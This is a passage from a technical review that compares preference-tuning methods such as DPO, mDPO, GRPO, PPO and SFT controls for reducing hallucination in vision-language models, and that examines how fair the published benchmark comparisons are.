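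DPO always rewards a wider gap, though less and less. SLiC stops once the gap reaches 1, and IPO penalises going past it.

| Loss | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MMHalBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.09 | 3.16 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| IPO | 87.62 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 82.34 | 43.99 | 69.81 |
| SLiC | 88.28 | 3.17 | 3.15 | 81.99 | 41.51 | 74.32 |

Replacing DPO with IPO or SLiC hardly changes the hallucination scores, but it avoids DPO's drop on LLaVA-Bench. PPO scores 80.17 on that test, above DPO but below IPO and SLiC. PPO's small lead over DPO is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning versus offline training in general, since changing the offline loss function was enough to reverse it.

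### Later runs on LLaVA-1.5

The closest later comparison is in *OViP*, where Liu and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes with offline DPO and with GRPO. Like RLOO, GRPO scores a group of answers to each prompt, but it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the hydrant example, the correct answer would get 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, supplied the online scores by comparing each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4o judged the answers on MMHal-Bench.

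| Base | Method | AMBER CHAIR (lower is better) | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench, responses (lower is better) | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 7.1 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 1.90 | 57.2 |
| 7B | DPO | 3.7 | 48.9 | 26.6 | 2.35 | 56.7 |
| 7B | GRPO | 4.8 | 51.2 | 35.0 | 2.45 | 58.7 |
| 13B | None | 6.5 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 2.24 | 62.6 |
| 13B | DPO | 3.6 | 50.6 | 25.0 | 2.53 | 65.3 |
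| 13B | GRPO | 3.8 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 2.38 | 66.7 |

At 7B, the model trained with DPO hallucinates less in descriptions, while the one trained with GRPO mentions more of what is in the image. At 13B, the two hallucinate at nearly the same rate in descriptions, and the GRPO model still has better coverage. On LLaVA-1.6, by contrast, DPO raised recall and PPO slightly lowered it. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always give better coverage than DPO. Which method has better coverage probably depends on the chosen answers in the DPO data and on what the scorer rewards.

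This comparison was also unequal. GRPO was trained for two passes through the data and DPO for one, and DPO used an existing dataset instead of Qwen's scores. A second pass might not have helped DPO, though, because Liu and colleagues found that training on the external dataset led to severe overfitting in the second round, while online training kept improving results.

They also ran a cleaner test of the effect of new answers alone. In both versions the VLM wrote the answers and the DPO loss was the same, but the offline version sampled and filtered all its answers before training. After one pass, the online version scored at least 4 points higher on an index of five benchmarks. The index measures each gain relative to the gain from two passes of the OViP method, which scores 10 by definition, so 4 points is an average of 40% of OViP's improvement per benchmark. This is the best evidence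 here that updating the answers during training helps, though the team's own method depends on doing so.

It is less clear whether a model's own answers beat answers from elsewhere. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a second round of DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one, the model had written both answers in each pair. The other replaced the chosen answer with the dataset's reference answer but kept the same prompts, rejected answers and loss. The model hallucinated in 13.7% of Object HalBench descriptions after training on its own answers and in 24.3% after training with the reference answers. Its MMHal-Bench scores were 2.86 and 2.40, respectively.

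They explain the result with the formula DPO is derived from, in which tuning multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 20. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into 5 to 1, but an answer that starts at 1 to 10,000 only reaches 1 to 500, so it stays rare even though training favours it.

However, the first round had already used reference answers as the chosen ones, so the losing version may have had little left to learn from them. Liu and colleagues got a different result when they started from untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B. DPO on a fixed set of the model's own answers scored 2.06 on MMHal-Bench, against 2.35 for DPO on the external dataset. They suggest that the untuned model's answers are too similar for it to learn much from them at first. Training on a model's own answers may work best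 after a first round on answers from another source.

All these runs use LLaVA models. A brief search found no matched comparison of reinforcement learning with DPO on a Qwen-VL model, scored on hallucination. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) reports that DAPO, a successor to GRPO, raised accuracy on its hallucination test from 57.5 to 70.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 66.9 to 77.8 for the 7B version. These are gains over the untuned models, so they don't show how DPO would have done on the same data.

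### Reading published rankings

Many tables place LLaVA-RLHF, the best-known VLM tuned with PPO, well below models tuned with DPO. Yu, Xu and colleagues list it under LLaVA-1.5-7B in their table, as if that were its base model. Sun and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-RLHF, started from their own SFT model, which had a lower image resolution and is missing from the table. A reader could easily conclude that reinforcement learning did harm, because 46.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's AMBER responses contain a hallucination, compared with 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yu, Xu and colleagues warn in the caption that some results are not directly comparable, but in the text they still cite LLaVA-RLHF's low scores as a sign that a hallucination classifier works better than a reward model.

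In the same table, LLaVA-RLHF scores 51.3% on Object HalBench and the new DPO-based model scores 12.3%, a gap of 39 points. In Liu and colleagues' runs, DPO and GRPO were at most 8.4 points apart on the equivalent measure, and a different method did better at each of the two model sizes. Most of the published gap therefore probably comes from the base model, the data and the judge. The evidence does not support ranking either DPO or reinforcement learning above the other for reducing hallucination. It does suggest that DPO is easier to get working, since it learned from POVID's pairs and reinforcement learning could not, though a stronger reward model might remove that advantage.

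## Comparing variants of DPO on one base model and dataset

Two variants of DPO are easier to compare under equal conditions than DPO and reinforcement learning, because both variants can start from the same base model and train on the same stored pairs, with only the loss changed. DPO can teach a VLM to prefer certain wording without making its answers depend more on the image, and most of the losses below try to fix this.

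### DPO with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on Bunny-3B, a small VLM, with 10,000 pairs from the Silkie dataset. They then repeated the run after deleting every image from the training data. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

The DPO loss allows this to happen. Let $\rho(y\mid m)$ be the log-ratio for answer $y$ when both models see image $m$, and $\rho(y\mid\varnothing)$ the log-ratio when they see only the question. Then

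$$\rho(y\mid m) = \rho(y\mid\varnothing) + \big[\rho(y\mid m) - \rho(y\mid\varnothing)\big]$$

The loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, and the first term alone can widen it. In the hydrant example, the model could learn that "yellow" is a better answer than "red" to any question about a cap. That would lower the loss as much as checking the image would, but the model would answer incorrectly when the cap is red.

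With images, DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, which could be chance on a test with 96 questions. The images added nothing measurable to this run, but because the overall improvement was so small, the experiment doesn't show that DPO always ignores images.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, found more direct evidence with a different dataset, RLHF-V. They tracked both log-ratios during DPO training, and for chosen answers, the text-only one rose faster than the one with the image.

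### The mDPO loss

Wang and colleagues add two terms to DPO. For the image-conditional term, they keep the question and chosen answer fixed and change the image. With $m_w$ for the original image and $m_l$ for a small random crop of it, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w\mid m_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_w\mid m_l)\big)$$

If training makes "The cap is yellow" more probable by the same factor with both images, the two log-ratios cancel and this loss stays at 0.693. The model can lower the loss only by responding to the difference between the images.

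The other term, called an anchor, penalises the model for making the chosen answer less probable than it was at the start:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w\mid m_w) - \delta\big)$$

By default, $\delta$ is 0. In the earlier worked example, the DPO loss was 0.513 whether the log-probability of the correct answer rose from −5.0 to −4.0 or fell to −6.0. The anchor loss is 0.644 for the rise and 0.744 for the fall. The mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss and these two terms.

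*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that mDPO's image term does not follow from DPO's derivation. In DPO, the part of the reward that depends only on the input cancels. Two different images give two such parts, and mDPO drops them without showing that they are equal. The term may still work, but it is a heuristic and not another way of writing the RLHF objective.

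The DPO and mDPO runs below shared their data, learning rate, β and number of epochs.

| Base model | Loss | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 2.11 | 43.0 | 9.8 | 75.6 | 64.9 |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 74.1 | 58.9 |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 54.7 | 7.4 | 51.8 | 34.7 |
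| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 6.5 | 55.1 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 4.4 | 52.4 | 24.5 |

On MMHal-Bench, mDPO leads DPO by 0.68 with Bunny and 0.25 with LLaVA. About half of Bunny's lead comes from the 12 questions with a false premise, such as those about an object that isn't in the image. On these questions, the mean rating rises from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. Part of the improvement on AMBER comes from describing less of the image, since Cover falls by nearly 7 points for Bunny.

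The two added terms seem to depend on each other. With Bunny, adding only the anchor to DPO raises the MMHal-Bench score by 0.08 and adding only the image term raises it by 0.22, but adding both raises it by 0.68.

### Re-training mDPO in other groups' experiments

Two other groups retrained DPO and mDPO as baselines for their own methods. *LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) again used 10,000 Silkie pairs, while Liu and colleagues made their own preference data from 21,400 images and prompts. Each cell in the table below gives the DPO score, then the mDPO score.

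| Source | Base model | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Bunny-3B | 2.28 → 2.96 | 44.3 → 27.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.14 → 2.39 | 49.0 → 35.7 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.00 → 2.40 | 42.3 → 30.7 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 → 2.50 | 38.3 → 33.3 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | Idefics2-8B | 2.48 → 2.80 | 6.0 → 7.3 |
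| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.44 → 2.71 | 12.9 → 19.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.65 → 2.93 | 15.4 → 20.9 |

mDPO has the higher MMHal-Bench rating in all seven comparisons. Several of the gaps would be too small to trust on their own, but together they make a fairly strong case, especially as the groups used different data and judges.

The Object HalBench results are mixed. The increase for Idefics2 is about four descriptions out of 300, so it could be chance. The increases in Liu and colleagues' runs are harder to attribute to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the captions behind their preference data left out fine detail, but DPO did better when trained on the same pairs. Whatever the cause, mDPO's advantage in detailed descriptions seems to depend on the data.

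Wang and colleagues also report in the original paper that DPO did not improve with more Silkie data, but Chen and Li found that it did on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.25 to 2.68 and then 2.80 as they went from 1,000 to 10,000 and then 30,000 pairs from the same source, VLFeedback.

The evidence that newer methods beat mDPO comes only from the papers that introduced them. LPOI gradually masks an important object in the image and trains the model to assign a lower probability to the chosen answer as more of the object disappears. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench is 24.3%, compared with 30.7% for mDPO, and the two methods tie on MMHal-Bench. SymMPO, from Liu and colleagues, pairs each image with a similar one, generates a good answer for the second image, and trains the model to prefer the right answer for each. On the same base model, it scores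 0.18 higher than mDPO on MMHal-Bench and matches it on Object HalBench.

### EMPO on two datasets

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, extend the idea to the question. Their method, EMPO, adds one DPO-style term that compares the original image with an edited one and another that compares the original question with an edited one. It also gives more weight to words that name important objects. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with EMPO on two datasets.

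| Data | Loss | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER yes/no F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.36 | 52.3 | 77.7 |
| POVID | DPO | 2.15 | 48.9 | 78.9 |
| POVID | EMPO | 2.58 | 38.1 | 87.1 |
| RLAIF-V | DPO | 2.70 | 19.1 | 81.5 |
| RLAIF-V | EMPO | 3.21 | 7.2 | 87.7 |

EMPO beats DPO on every measure with both datasets, but the introduction overstates the gap. It gives 85.9% as EMPO's reduction in hallucination on Object HalBench compared with DPO, while the results section gives that figure as the reduction from the untuned model. Compared with DPO, the reduction is 62.6% with the RLAIF-V data and 22.1% with POVID.

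EMPO and DPO also don't train on quite the same data. Only EMPO uses the edited versions, which Wu and colleagues made with GPT-4o-mini, an object detector and an image generator. When they replaced the edited questions with random ones, EMPO's MMHal-Bench score fell from 3.21 to 2.70, the same as DPO's. EMPO's lead on that test may therefore come as much from the added data as from the loss.

### A penalty for text-only learning

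Chen and Li need no new data for their Language Bias Penalty (LBP). They add a term that grows when an answer becomes more probable without the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LBP}} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho(y\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

They add a new term to DPO with mDPO's anchor, and also report results for DPO with and without the anchor. This lets readers separate the new term's contribution from the anchor's.

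| Data | Base model | MMHal-Bench: DPO / with anchor / LBP | Object HalBench, responses: DPO / with anchor / LBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 5.7k | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.11 / 2.42 / 2.91 | 11.0 / 15.8 / 12.3 |
| RLHF-V, 5.7k | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.61 / 2.83 / 3.01 | 9.0 / 14.6 / 10.7 |
| VLFeedback, 1k | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.25 / 2.39 / 2.42 | 56.0 / 55.0 / 54.5 |
| VLFeedback, 10k | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.68 / 2.77 / 2.82 | 42.4 / 38.3 / 37.1 |
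| VLFeedback, 30k | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.80 / 3.02 / 3.05 | 33.5 / 31.2 / 30.1 |

On RLHF-V with the 7B model, the penalty adds 0.49 to the MMHal-Bench score. On VLFeedback it adds only 0.03 to 0.05, and most of LBP's lead over plain DPO comes from the anchor.

With RLHF-V data, plain DPO has the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench. Chen and Li attribute this to the metric, since a model can improve its CHAIR score by repeatedly mentioning a few obvious objects. Such repetition can reduce the share of mentions that are wrong, but it does not directly reduce the share of responses with an error, which is also lowest for plain DPO.

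The human evaluation offers a better explanation. Annotators checked descriptions of 100 images and found that plain DPO had reduced the number of invented objects, the only errors Object HalBench measures, but increased almost every other type of error, such as wrong attributes and counts.

Chen and Li's main table also lists V-DPO and MFPO, two earlier DPO variants, as directly comparable because both use the same base model and data as LBP. But Chen and Li don't say that they re-trained either method, so the training settings and evaluation may differ. On MMHal-Bench, LBP scores 0.75 higher than V-DPO and 0.22 higher than MFPO with LLaVA-1.5-7B. With the 13B model, its lead over MFPO shrinks to 0.07. MFPO's responses mention more of the annotated objects at both sizes.

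### INFUSE on LLaVA-1.6

INFUSE departs further from DPO by training the model's internal representations and adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers. The table gives results from the controlled comparison by Sarker and colleagues on LLaVA-1.6-7B.

| Method | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover | AMBER Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 14.1 | 8.3 | 61.0 | 4.2 |
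| DPO | 2.3 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 57.1 | 3.6 |
| CHiP | 3.1 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 55.4 | 1.8 |
| INFUSE | 3.87 | 4.87 | 3.1 | 68.1 | 2.9 |

INFUSE beats DPO on 10 of the paper's 11 metrics and beats CHiP on 9. Cover rises by 7 points, so INFUSE, unlike mDPO with Bunny, does not reduce hallucination by making responses less complete.

The MMHal-Bench figures need checking, though. The benchmark has eight question types with 12 questions each, so the overall rating should equal the average of the eight type ratings, as it does in mDPO's results. The paper reports overall ratings of 3.87 for INFUSE and 2.3 for DPO, but their type ratings average 3.43 and 2.73. Using these averages, INFUSE's lead over DPO would be 0.70 instead of 1.57, and its lead over CHiP would be 0.59 instead of 0.77.

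CHiP, which uses image preferences as mDPO does, beats DPO on 9 of the 11 metrics, consistent with the advantage Fu and colleagues reported when they introduced it. This result is a second case in which a group with a competing method found a benefit from a loss that uses image preferences.

### The same result against matched and copied rows

The EMPO and LBP papers both include their own DPO runs and a copied row for mDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so each method's advantage can be calculated against either DPO or mDPO. The table gives the new method's score minus the competitor's, so the new method is better when the number is positive on MMHal-Bench or negative on Object HalBench.

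| New method | Competitor | Source of the competitor's score | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPO, RLAIF-V data | DPO | Re-trained on the same pairs | +0.51 | −12.0 |
| EMPO, RLAIF-V data | mDPO | Copied | +0.82 | −28.5 |
| EMPO, RLAIF-V data | RLAIF-V | Copied | +0.15 | −1.3 |
| LBP, RLHF-V data | DPO with anchor | Trained on the same pairs | +0.49 | −3.5 |
| LBP, RLHF-V data | DPO | Trained on the same pairs | +0.80 | +1.3 |
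| LBP, RLHF-V data | mDPO | Copied | +0.52 | −23.4 |

LBP appears to lower the Object HalBench rate by 23.4 points compared with the copied mDPO row. The reduction is only 3.5 points compared with DPO with the anchor, and LBP's rate is 1.3 points higher than plain DPO's. Most of the apparent advantage over mDPO must therefore come from something other than the penalty, most likely the data, because plain DPO trained on RLHF-V already has a rate of 11.0%, while mDPO trained on Silkie's ranked pairs has a rate of 35.7%.

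EMPO beats the copied row by more than twice as much as it beats re-trained DPO. Here too, DPO alone does much better on the new paper's data than mDPO did on Silkie's data.

Results copied from earlier papers don't always make the new method look better. EMPO leads the published RLAIF-V model by only 1.3 points on Object HalBench, but it leads re-trained DPO by 12.0. The published model went through repeated rounds of DPO and is much stronger than the baseline that Wu and colleagues trained. EMPO's lead of 0.15 over RLAIF-V on MMHal-Bench is uncertain, because untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 2.36 in Wu and colleagues' paper and 1.86 in the *RLAIF-V* paper.

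Wang and colleagues compare Bunny, tuned with mDPO on 10,000 pairs, with a copied result for Qwen-VL-Chat, tuned on Silkie's full 80,000. Bunny scores 2.96 on MMHal-Bench and Qwen-VL-Chat scores 3.01. They take this as a sign that the right loss can matter more than the amount of data. But the base models differ, and Qwen-VL-Chat scored 2.89 before tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of loss and data.

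### What is still unequal

A new loss usually requires more computation, even with the same base model and preference pairs. For each example, DPO computes the probabilities of two answers. mDPO also computes the probability of the chosen answer given the cropped image, for a total of three. EMPO needs four such computations, SymMPO needs five, and LPOI needs six when it uses five versions of each image. INFUSE encodes 100 masked versions of each image and trains for five epochs in each of its two stages.

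Some methods also use other models. LPOI uses an object detector to find what to mask, then checks the result with a VLM. SymMPO trains on additional answers for the similar images. mDPO and LBP make their extra comparisons from the original examples alone, so their results are better evidence of the loss's own effect.

Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Wang and colleagues tried four ways of making the rejected image and three sets of anchors, and tested them on two of the benchmarks used in their main results. They gave DPO the same general settings as mDPO, but those settings may suit one loss better than the other. The choice of rejected image can't explain mDPO's lead over DPO on Bunny, since even the worst option scored 2.81 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 2.28 for DPO.

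Independent re-training is a stronger check, because the group doing it has no reason to favour the older method. Two groups re-trained mDPO this way, and both found that it outperformed DPO on MMHal-Bench. The evidence for EMPO, LBP, INFUSE, SymMPO and LPOI comes from their developers' own runs, so the size of their gains is less certain.

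## Separating preference learning from additional supervised training

Even when a new loss beats DPO on identical pairs, part of its score may come from supervised learning rather than from preferences. This can happen in two ways. Developers may add data to the SFT mixture before preference tuning, then compare the finished model with one that never had the extra data. The chosen answers may also act as ordinary training examples during preference tuning, since a model can learn from good answers without seeing bad ones. In that case, the rejected answers contribute less than they seem to.

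Some methods explicitly include supervised training. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds an SFT loss to DPO because DPO alone on a large dataset could make a VLM repeat itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* adds an SFT step before DPO, and this step nearly halves two of the measured hallucination rates.

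### Building an SFT control

An SFT control is a model that gets ordinary supervised training on the same examples as the preference-tuned model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, explain the relation between the two kinds of training. SFT minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for a good answer $y$. With $h$ again standing for the gap $\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l)$, differentiating the DPO loss for one pair gives

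$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_l)\big]$$

Zhu and colleagues write a different weight in front of the same bracket. The first term in the bracket is an SFT step on the chosen answer, and the second makes the rejected answer less probable. An SFT control keeps only the first term, without the weight in front of the bracket.

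But DPO does not always have a supervised effect. In the hydrant example, the DPO loss fell by the same amount whether the correct answer became more or less probable. The SFT loss would fall in the first case and rise in the second. Developers can tell which case applies by recording the log-probabilities of the chosen answers during DPO.

To build the control, researchers start from the same checkpoint as the preference-tuned model and run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same images, prompts and chosen answers, without the rejected answers. They should choose the SFT learning rate separately, because the two losses can need very different rates, and use the same validation questions to choose settings for both models. The control's lead over the base model then measures what extra supervised training achieves, and the preference-tuned model's lead over the control measures what the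 rejected answers and the preference loss add.

How to interpret the result depends on where the chosen answers came from. Zhou and colleagues took POVID's from LLaVA's own SFT data, so a control trained on them would largely repeat what the model had already been taught. A flat score would show only that this model had little left to learn from those answers, not that good answers are useless in general.

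### LLaVA-RLHF stage by stage

When developers have enriched the SFT mixture, readers need a score for each stage. Sun and colleagues report these scores for LLaVA-RLHF. With the three added datasets (VQA-v2, A-OKVQA and Flickr30k), their SFT mixture had 220,000 examples, compared with LLaVA's 158,000. MMBench, in the table below, is a multiple-choice test of general ability. The last two columns show each stage's gain divided by the total gain.

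| Size | Benchmark | LLaVA | After added SFT | After RLHF | Share from SFT | Share from RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MMBench | 38.7 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 106% | −6% |
| 7B | POPE F1 | 76.0 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 122% | −22% |
| 7B | LLaVA-Bench | 81.0 | 86.3 | 94.1 | 40% | 60% |
| 7B | MMHal-Bench | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.05 | 42% | 58% |
| 13B | MMBench | 47.5 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 79% | 21% |
| 13B | POPE F1 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 81.9 | 119% | −19% |
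| 13B | LLaVA-Bench | 84.9 | 85.2 | 95.6 | 3% | 97% |
| 13B | MMHal-Bench | 1.11 | 2.43 | 2.53 | 93% | 7% |

An SFT share above 100% means RLHF reversed some of the gain from SFT. The added supervised data accounts for most or all of the improvement on MMBench and POPE, while RLHF accounts for most of it on LLaVA-Bench.

On POPE, the added data seems mainly to have corrected a bias toward answering "yes". The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, but LLaVA-7B answered "yes" to 77.3% of all questions. After SFT on a mixture with 83,000 yes/no questions, this share fell to 47.1%. RLHF then lowered it to 41.8%, so the model missed more objects that were present.

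The MMHal-Bench shares are less reliable. Sun and colleagues give two scores for LLaVA-7B, and starting the 7B calculation from the other one, 1.3, raises SFT's share from 42% to 61%. They also wrote the benchmark's questions so that LLaVA-13B, the 13B baseline, would hallucinate on them, and its score of 1.11 is the lowest of the 11 models they list. Almost any other model would do better on questions selected this way, so the selection may account for part of the 1.32 points attributed to SFT in the table. LLaVA also predates Vicuna 1.5, so the first step probably includes a newer language model as well as new data.

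Sun and colleagues also added the three datasets one at a time. With VQA-v2 alone, the 7B model scored 2.0 on MMHal-Bench, close to the 2.1 reported for the finished model in the same table. But it scored only 30.4 on LLaVA-Bench and had presumably learned to answer in very few words. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, so the 2.0 is weaker evidence than it looks that SFT can produce most of the improvement.

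The RLHF stage includes supervised information too. About 22,000 of its 72,000 prompts are questions with known answers, and the model received an extra reward for answering them correctly. The reward model also had access to human-written captions or explanations. RLHF's shares in the table therefore include whatever the VLM learned from those answers and captions. Separating this from preference learning would require an SFT control trained on the same labelled questions, and the results don't include one.

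A smaller experiment comes closer to a control. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of chosen answers, but its reward model can select good examples for SFT. Sun and colleagues used their reward model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's original data and trained on the rest. The three models scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 81.0 for LLaVA, and their other scores barely changed. Plain RLHF without the added datasets reached 85.4. The comparison is loose because that run used a different reward model and additional prompts, but it suggests that RLHF does more than select good answers to imitate.

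### VQAv2 training and image cropping in RLHF-V

Yu and colleagues ran a similar check for RLHF-V. They trained Muffin on VQAv2 before preference tuning and report how often it hallucinated after that supervised stage alone. The first four rows come from their human evaluation, MHumanEval.

| Responses with a hallucination | Muffin | VQAv2 training only | RLHF-V | Share of reduction from VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
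| All types | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% | 50% |
| Objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% | −6% |
| Positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% | −8% |
| Numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 77% |
| MMHal-Bench | 68.8% | 58.3% | 52.1% | 63% |

Half of the overall reduction came before the model was trained on any human corrections, but the two stages fixed different errors. VQAv2 training greatly reduced counting errors but did not reduce invented objects or wrong positions, where the 0.7-point increase in errors is one response out of 146. All of the improvement on those came from the corrections. In the abstract, Yu and colleagues credit 1,400 annotated samples with a 34.8% reduction in hallucination. This is fair because the figure is for objects, but the same claim would not be fair for counting errors.

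The RLHF-V paper also tested random image cropping, a common way of varying training images. A crop can remove an object that the accompanying text still mentions, which in effect trains the model to describe things that are not in the image. With cropping, the overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 59.6% and position errors from 7.5% to 13.7%. Object errors fell from 21.9% to 18.5%, which does not fit this explanation, although the difference is only five responses. The VQAv2 score also dropped by 2.9 points. A group that copied RLHF-V's data and loss but left cropping on would therefore get a worse model for reasons unrelated to preference learning.

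In another experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and its hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's. They conclude that the descriptions contained more detail than the model could recognize, so it learned to guess. Supervised training on good answers can evidently do harm, so an SFT control will not always score above the base model.

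An SFT control for RLHF-V would train the VQAv2 model on the 1,400 corrected answers without showing it the originals. Training on GPT-4V's descriptions is not an equivalent test, because they are very different from the corrected answers. None of the ablations includes the SFT control, so they separate the two stages but can't show how much training on the corrected answers alone would have improved the model.

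### Nine DPO variants against SFT on medical models

*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, January 2026) does include such a control. The researchers tuned two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. For each VLM, they sampled 10,000 instructions from the data its developers had trained it on, and used them both for SFT and for building preference pairs.

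The comparison includes eight DPO variants adapted from general research and one medical variant, MMedPO. In most of them, the chosen half of a pair is the original image with the dataset's answer, which is exactly what SFT trains on. The variants differ mainly in the rejected half. "NLL" means that an SFT loss on the chosen answer was added. The scores are accuracies averaged over three sets of questions about medical images.

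| Training | Rejected half of the pair | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| SFT | – | 41.0 | 51.9 |
| Text-Hallu | Answer with errors from GPT-4o | 41.3 | 53.2 |
| Text-Hallu + NLL | As above | 42.0 | 51.7 |
| Text-Noise | Model's own answer to a noisy image | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| Text-Noise + NLL | As above | 40.6 | 52.4 |
| IRPO | Worst of 20 answers by the model (the best is chosen) | 39.0 | 52.7 |
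| Image-Noise | Noisy image | 40.0 | 49.6 |
| Image-ROI | Image with noise in the important region | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| mDPO | Cropped image, and the model's answer to it | 41.9 | 50.9 |
| MMedPO | GPT-4o's answer, and noise in the important region | 40.1 | 51.8 |

All 18 DPO runs improved on the untuned models, so without the SFT comparison, every variant would have looked like a success for preference learning. But 10 of the runs scored lower than SFT, 1 tied and 7 scored higher, and only Text-Hallu beat SFT on both models. The average DPO gain was 1.8 points on LLaVA-Med and 2.7 on HuatuoGPT-Vision, compared with 2.3 and 2.8 for SFT. SFT achieved about 70% of the gain of the best of the nine DPO variants for each model, even when that variant was chosen after seeing the results.

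Kim and colleagues estimated the uncertainty using a bootstrap with 100 resamples. Each resample contains as many questions as the test set, drawn at random with replacement, so some questions repeat and others are left out. The spread of the 100 scores shows how much a result depends on the choice of questions. It does not cover differences between training runs, since every resample uses answers from the same trained model.

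The results table gives no spread, but a rough calculation is possible from the sizes of the three question sets (451, 1,061 and 6,719). If each set counts equally and accuracy is near 41% on all of them, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{451} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{1061} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{6719}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

For the difference between two models that answer the same questions to be distinguishable from chance, it would then have to be at least 1.2 points at a correlation of 0.8, or 1.8 points at a correlation of 0.5. The best DPO variants lead SFT by 1.0 and 1.3 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 1,061 questions in the second set concern only 96 images. The 7 wins and 10 losses are therefore best read as a draw.

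### Matching the SFT and DPO runs

A tie between SFT and DPO means little if one method had better training settings. Kim and colleagues tuned the settings for each method separately, using LLaVA-Med and a validation set from one of the three question sets. They tried five learning rates for SFT, each for one to three epochs, and three learning rates for DPO. They chose three epochs for both, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. Using DPO's rate for both would have made SFT's training steps one-twentieth as large.

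The search does not clearly give SFT an advantage. The chosen SFT setting scored 0.44 on the validation set, while several others scored 0.45. For DPO, the search results cover only Text-Hallu with the NLL loss, so the shared rate may work less well for some of the other eight variants.

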